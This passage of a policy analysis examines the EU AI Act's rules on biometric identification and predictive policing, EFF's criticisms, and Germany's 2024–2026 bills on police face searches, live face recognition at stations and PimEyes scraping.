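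The criticism that questions remain open is justified, since it is unsettled how long a "significant delay" is, what "confirm" means and what the categorisation clause covers. The Act also defines RBI as comparison with a "reference database", so it may not cover the face tracking that EFF wants legislators to include.

EFF is right that the Act's limits on predictive policing are weak, but it is less exact about why. The Act bans predicting that a person will commit a crime "based solely" on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover a system that also uses other information, or one that supports a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime. EDRi concluded that most predictive policing systems remain legal. This is mainly because the ban itself is so narrow, and less because of any exception for the police.

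### Are the exceptions narrow and under judicial control?

The negotiators defend the rules by arguing that police may use live RBI only with independent approval and only in what the recitals call "exhaustively listed and narrowly defined situations". The Council presidency also called the exceptions "clearly defined".

The definitions are fairly clear for victims of abduction and trafficking and for suspects. EDRi conceded that the conditions were narrower than governments had wanted, but the list of offences still covers drug trafficking and environmental crime even when nobody is in immediate danger. EDRi suggested that national parliaments remove such offences. The terrorism exception is the loosest, because a "foreseeable" attack need not be imminent. A police force could argue that an attack is foreseeable at every large public event. The judge would still have to see "objective evidence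 or clear indications", so a general fear of terrorism should not be enough.

Austria, one of the governments that negotiated the exceptions, stated before the Council's final vote that they were "too far-reaching" and did not match its understanding of proportionate interference with fundamental rights. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) argued that the Act still allows broad use of live RBI. A country could authorise such use if it adopted every exception, but without a national law, the ban on police use is complete.

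The claim of judicial control is reasonably accurate for live remote biometric identification. EDRi objected that in some countries a police body can grant administrative authorisations, but the Act requires the authority to be independent for live use. The objection is stronger for recordings, where the Act does not use the word "independent". EDRi also claims in its guide that police can skip the fundamental rights assessment in urgent cases. This misreads the Act, which only lets them register the system later in such cases.

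It is unclear how much that assessment protects anyone. The Council presidency told the ambassadors that the Act contained a "light version" of the duty, which was "relatively easy to comply with". It also assured them that the compromise had kept all the exceptions for law enforcement in the Council's revised negotiating mandate. Some of these exceptions concern how systems are tested more than how they are used on the street. For example, police can in urgent cases put a high-risk system into service before it has passed the usual conformity checks.

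Outsiders will have limited means of checking how police use the exceptions. The notifications to supervisors leave out sensitive operational data, and the Commission's annual reports will contain only aggregated figures. The template for the national reports does include how many authorisation requests judges and other authorities decided, and the results. Readers will be able to tell from these figures if nearly every request is approved, but not whether the requests deserved approval.

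## National laws and EFF's later demands, 2024 to 2026

After the AI Act became law without the ban EFF had sought, EFF turned to national governments. In December 2024 it called on member states to prohibit biometric surveillance in their own laws. It also wanted EU agencies to refrain from such surveillance, especially at Europe's borders. EFF repeated the call for national bans in a 2025 series about its work in Europe, which criticised "Germany's rush to introduce biometric surveillance". In 2026 Germany's parliament voted to let the federal police use live face recognition at railway stations. It also considered bills that would let police search the internet for a suspect's face.

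### What a national ban would change

The Act expressly lets member states pass stricter laws on RBI, whether live or retrospective. The effect of a national ban would depend on the type of use.

A government that wants to keep police from using live RBI does not need to pass a law, because the exceptions to the Act's ban need a national law to take effect. The Bundesnetzagentur confirms this in its summary of the guidelines on prohibited practices, which the European Commission published on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. A national statute that repeated the ban would add little, because a later parliament could repeal it about as easily as it could pass a law allowing live RBI.

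The Act permits post RBI unless a member state restricts it, and its ban on live use does not extend to border controls. EFF's demand would require new legislation in both areas. National parliaments cannot legislate for EU agencies such as Frontex, the border agency, which is presumably why EFF addressed the agencies separately.

EFF's recommendations cover these demands in only two sentences and do not define "biometric surveillance". They link to Adam Schwartz's 2021 argument against government face recognition, so EFF probably had public authorities in mind rather than companies that obtain consent. In the 2025 series, EFF also mentioned working with national groups to end police use in the UK, where the AI Act does not apply.

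### The German security package of 2024

The German debate began with the case of Daniela Klette, an alleged left-wing terrorist who had gone underground in the 1990s. Kolain (2025) describes the case in *Regulatory sandboxes in law enforcement*. At the end of 2023, journalists working on a podcast put her police photograph into PimEyes, an internet search engine for faces, and found her in Facebook pictures of a capoeira group in Berlin. Police followed the lead and arrested her a few weeks later. Many people then asked why journalists could use a tool that the police were not allowed to use.

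After a knife attack in Solingen in August 2024, the German government proposed a "security package" that would have let federal police compare a suspect's face or voice with everything publicly available on the internet. The Federal Office for Migration and Refugees, which decides asylum claims, would have gained a similar power to identify people without papers.

EFF objected that any photo or video posted online, including pictures of political protests, would become part of the government's surveillance infrastructure. It warned that authorities could use them to build detailed profiles of people's lives. EFF also criticised the lack of meaningful protection against racial bias, and argued that the package broke the governing coalition's promise to prevent biometric surveillance. EFF did not discuss the Klette case in its post, though the case is the best evidence that such searches can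 find people police have failed to find for decades.

The Bundestag, the lower house, approved the package with added safeguards. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, then rejected the police powers, but the asylum office's power became law. This was only a partial success for the opponents, and their arguments contributed little to it. According to Kolain, the conservatives who opposed the package in the Bundesrat complained that the Bundestag had weakened it. The surviving power applies to asylum seekers, who are among the people EFF most wanted to protect. AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition as a Trojan horse* (2025) warned that officials might reject a valid asylum claim because of a misleading picture, such as one that shows the applicant near a wanted person by chance.

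### Did the package contravene the AI Act?

EFF claimed that the proposal contravened the Act, which it described as banning AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases". The actual ban is narrower. As the Bundesnetzagentur sets out, it applies only if all of these conditions are met:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The purpose is to create or expand a face recognition database.
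- The system fills the database through untargeted scraping, which means collecting images automatically without looking for particular people or groups.
- The images come from the internet or CCTV footage.

EFF's description leaves out the last two conditions. Taken literally, it would also cover software that adds arrest photographs to a police database, which the ban does not prohibit. The ban took effect only on 2 February 2025, so in autumn 2024 the conflict was still a few months away.

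The package also did not order anyone to scrape images. It gave police the power to compare faces, and whether they could use that power legally depends on how such a search works. If police have a photograph of an unknown man and want to find where else his face appears online, the software needs a template of every face it compares with his. It cannot realistically download and measure billions of pictures for each search, so someone has to collect and index them beforehand.

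In *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Köver (2026) reported that two legal and technical assessments had reached this conclusion. The Bundestag's research service produced one, and AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns against such searches, commissioned the other. The research service's opinion carries more weight because the service works for members of all parties.

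The ban probably would not apply to a narrower search, such as one that collected pictures only from the 300 accounts that follow a suspect's old profile, because police would be targeting a particular group. It also covers only images of faces, so it would not prevent a search for a voice. EFF described the ban too broadly, but its conclusion was sound because the government wanted police to be able to search for a face across the whole public internet.

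### The government's answer: no permanent database

The coalition behind the 2024 package collapsed before it could try again, so EFF's argument about a broken promise no longer applied. In spring 2026, a new government of conservatives and Social Democrats proposed similar powers in three bills. According to Civic Space Watch's *Proposed surveillance laws expand biometric monitoring*, one bill covers general police work, another covers international terrorism, and the third changes criminal procedure. The bills would allow face searches and automated analysis of large collections of police data.

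The German government told critics that the bills would not create a state-controlled database of images stored indefinitely and that police would not search live images from public cameras, according to The Record's *German officials advance legislation that would expand law enforcement use of surveillance*.

This does not resolve the conflict with the Act, because the scraping ban also covers databases that are temporary or not controlled by the state. The Bundesnetzagentur, drawing on the Commission's guidelines, explains that a database can be temporary or decentralised and still count. Deleting the images after each search would therefore not make the scraping legal. The scraping would also be illegal if people had posted the pictures themselves, because posting a photo is not consent to its inclusion in such a database. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of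 Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Police could also leave the scraping to a company. Martina Link, vice-president of the Federal Criminal Police Office, told a Bundestag hearing in September 2026 that using a provider such as PimEyes would spare the authorities from collecting and storing public images themselves, which she said the AI Act forbids. Köver objected that these providers break the Act too, so police would be relying on somebody else's violation.

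It is less clear that the police would break the Act themselves. The ban covers the *use* of a system that creates or expands a database, and a police force could argue that it uses only the search function, not the scraper. This argument is weak if the company runs both as a single service and keeps adding faces while the police pay for access.

### Searching billions of faces

Justice minister Stefanie Hubig defended the bills by saying they would only speed up searches that officers may already do by hand, according to Biometric Update's *German gov’t retries pitch to let police use facial recognition*. But an automated internet-wide search is also different in kind, because it requires templates of everyone whose picture is online, including people who don't know they appear in the background of a stranger's photo. An officer who scrolls through the photos of a suspect's friends sees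 perhaps a few hundred people.

Comparing more faces also makes mistakes more likely. At the illustrative error rate used earlier, one false match in a million comparisons, a search of one billion faces would return about 1,000 strangers. To avoid this, a provider would have to set a much higher match threshold, which would miss more genuine pictures of the suspect. Police who run these searches routinely may be less careful than the journalists who looked for Klette, who had one person to find and strong reasons to check the result.

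Alexander Poitz of the police union GdP told the September hearing that the bills protect private communications and allow searches only for a specific reason and under set conditions. Those limits could reduce how often police search and whom they search for, but not the number of people in the database, because it has to exist before the first search.

### The bills in parliament

The Bundestag debated the three bills for half an hour at their first reading on 8 July 2026 and sent them to committees. On the same day, AlgorithmWatch handed over a petition against the bills with more than 167,000 signatures (Baack 2026, *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*). Among the opposition parties, the Left rejected biometric mass identification altogether, which is close to EFF's position, while the Greens were willing to allow online photo searches under certain conditions.

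Some of the opposition came from business. The internet industry association eco, which has about 1,000 members, objected that "the Internet is not a biometric search archive", according to Biometric Update's *Germany moves to allow police facial recognition searches of online images*. While eco accepted that police need effective digital tools, it wanted stricter legal limits.

Eight experts spoke at the September hearing. Their views ranged from approval to complete rejection, according to the Bundestag's official summary, *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026). Köver reported that almost all of them, apart from the police representatives, wanted changes. Markus Löffelmann, who teaches at a federal college for public administration, argued that the safeguards were inadequate. He denied that the Constitutional Court rulings the government had relied on, which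 concerned video surveillance and number-plate readers, could be applied to face searches on the internet.

The bills do not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026), published by the parliament's press service on 20 October, still described the data analysis powers as "planned".

In 2025, Kolain had suggested a slower route in which police, developers and lawmakers could design the technology and the law together in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised test environment that the Act provides for. The state could then avoid buying an expensive system that a court later prohibits, and could depend less on companies such as PimEyes. But better-designed software would still need a database of faces to search, so a sandbox would not by itself remove the conflict with the scraping ban.

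### Live face recognition at stations

A separate law on the federal police passed. In July 2026 the Bundestag voted to allow real-time face recognition in "special" dangerous situations at railway stations and other places under the force's control, according to taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026). The vote fell short of the required majority of all members. A second vote on 25 September reached that majority, according to ntv's *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse* (2026), and the Bundesrat approved the law the same day, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026). The September vote took place without a debate (Hausding, 2026, *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*), so the face recognition power probably survived unchanged.

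This is the opposite of what EFF had asked member states to do. It is also a reversal for Germany, whose government called for an EU-wide ban in 2021 and dissented from the Council's position in 2022. The AI Act allows such a law, but police may use the power only for the Act's permitted purposes and with its safeguards, however broadly German law defines a "special" danger.

In a test at Berlin's Südkreuz station, software wrongly flagged about one person in 200, or roughly 600 people a day, according to AlgorithmWatch. Newer software may be much more accurate, but even a low error rate can produce many false alerts at a station because so many people pass through.

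### Who enforces the scraping ban?

PimEyes shows how little a ban may achieve without an authority to enforce it. The company's business seems to closely match the untargeted scraping that the AI Act bans, yet in October 2026 it was still selling German users a subscription for €32.90 a month that allowed up to 75 searches a day. Köver (2026) reported in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* that Germany had no authority responsible for the Act's bans until summer 2026, when the Bundesnetzagentur took on the role. The agency can open an investigation on its own initiative. It had received one complaint about PimEyes and would not comment on current or planned proceedings.

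Data protection law has not stopped PimEyes either. The Hamburg data protection authority opened a case in 2020 and closed it in November 2025 because it doubted it could enforce a decision. noyb, an Austrian privacy group, sued the authority in April 2026 to make it act. According to The Record, noyb says the authority considers PimEyes illegal but has done nothing because the company is in Dubai.

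PimEyes's chief executive, Giorgi Gobronidze, told Biometric Update that the restrictions on biometric systems do not apply to his platform because it does not attribute an identity to anyone. That argument may hold under other rules, but it is weak against the scraping ban, which does not require the database to contain names.

If the German bills pass, police could become customers of a company that another German authority may have to bar from the market. EFF's 2024 request for "robust, rights-based enforcement" of the Act is therefore as relevant here as its request for new bans.

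### The Digital Omnibus and the delay for post RBI

The EU itself delayed some safeguards on biometric searches. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 postponed the Act's authorisation rule for post RBI until December 2027. The bans on scraping and on live RBI, which are not high-risk duties, have applied since February 2025.

The delay could matter in Germany. Matching a suspect's photograph with online images probably counts as post RBI, since it compares a face with a reference database without the person's participation. If the bills pass before December 2027, only German law and the older EU rules on police data would govern who must approve a search. Even once the EU authorisation rule applies, it exempts the initial identification of a potential suspect, which is one of the main reasons to search the internet for a face.

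Before the trilogue on the Omnibus began, forty organisations, including EDRi, had urged lawmakers to reject it. In their letter, Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act*, they named biometric identification as one of the high-risk uses against which people would lose timely protection. They also objected to proposals that would make it harder for fundamental rights bodies to demand documents directly from companies and public institutions. These bodies help monitor the high-risk systems that police use, which outsiders already have few ways to check.

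EFF did not sign this letter, though it does join EDRi on some related issues. In the 2025 series, EFF described a joint letter against giving police "unfettered capacities" to access data. That letter concerned an EU expert group on law enforcement. EFF wrote its objection to face searches about the German package of 2024, but it applies equally well to the similar searches in the 2026 bills.
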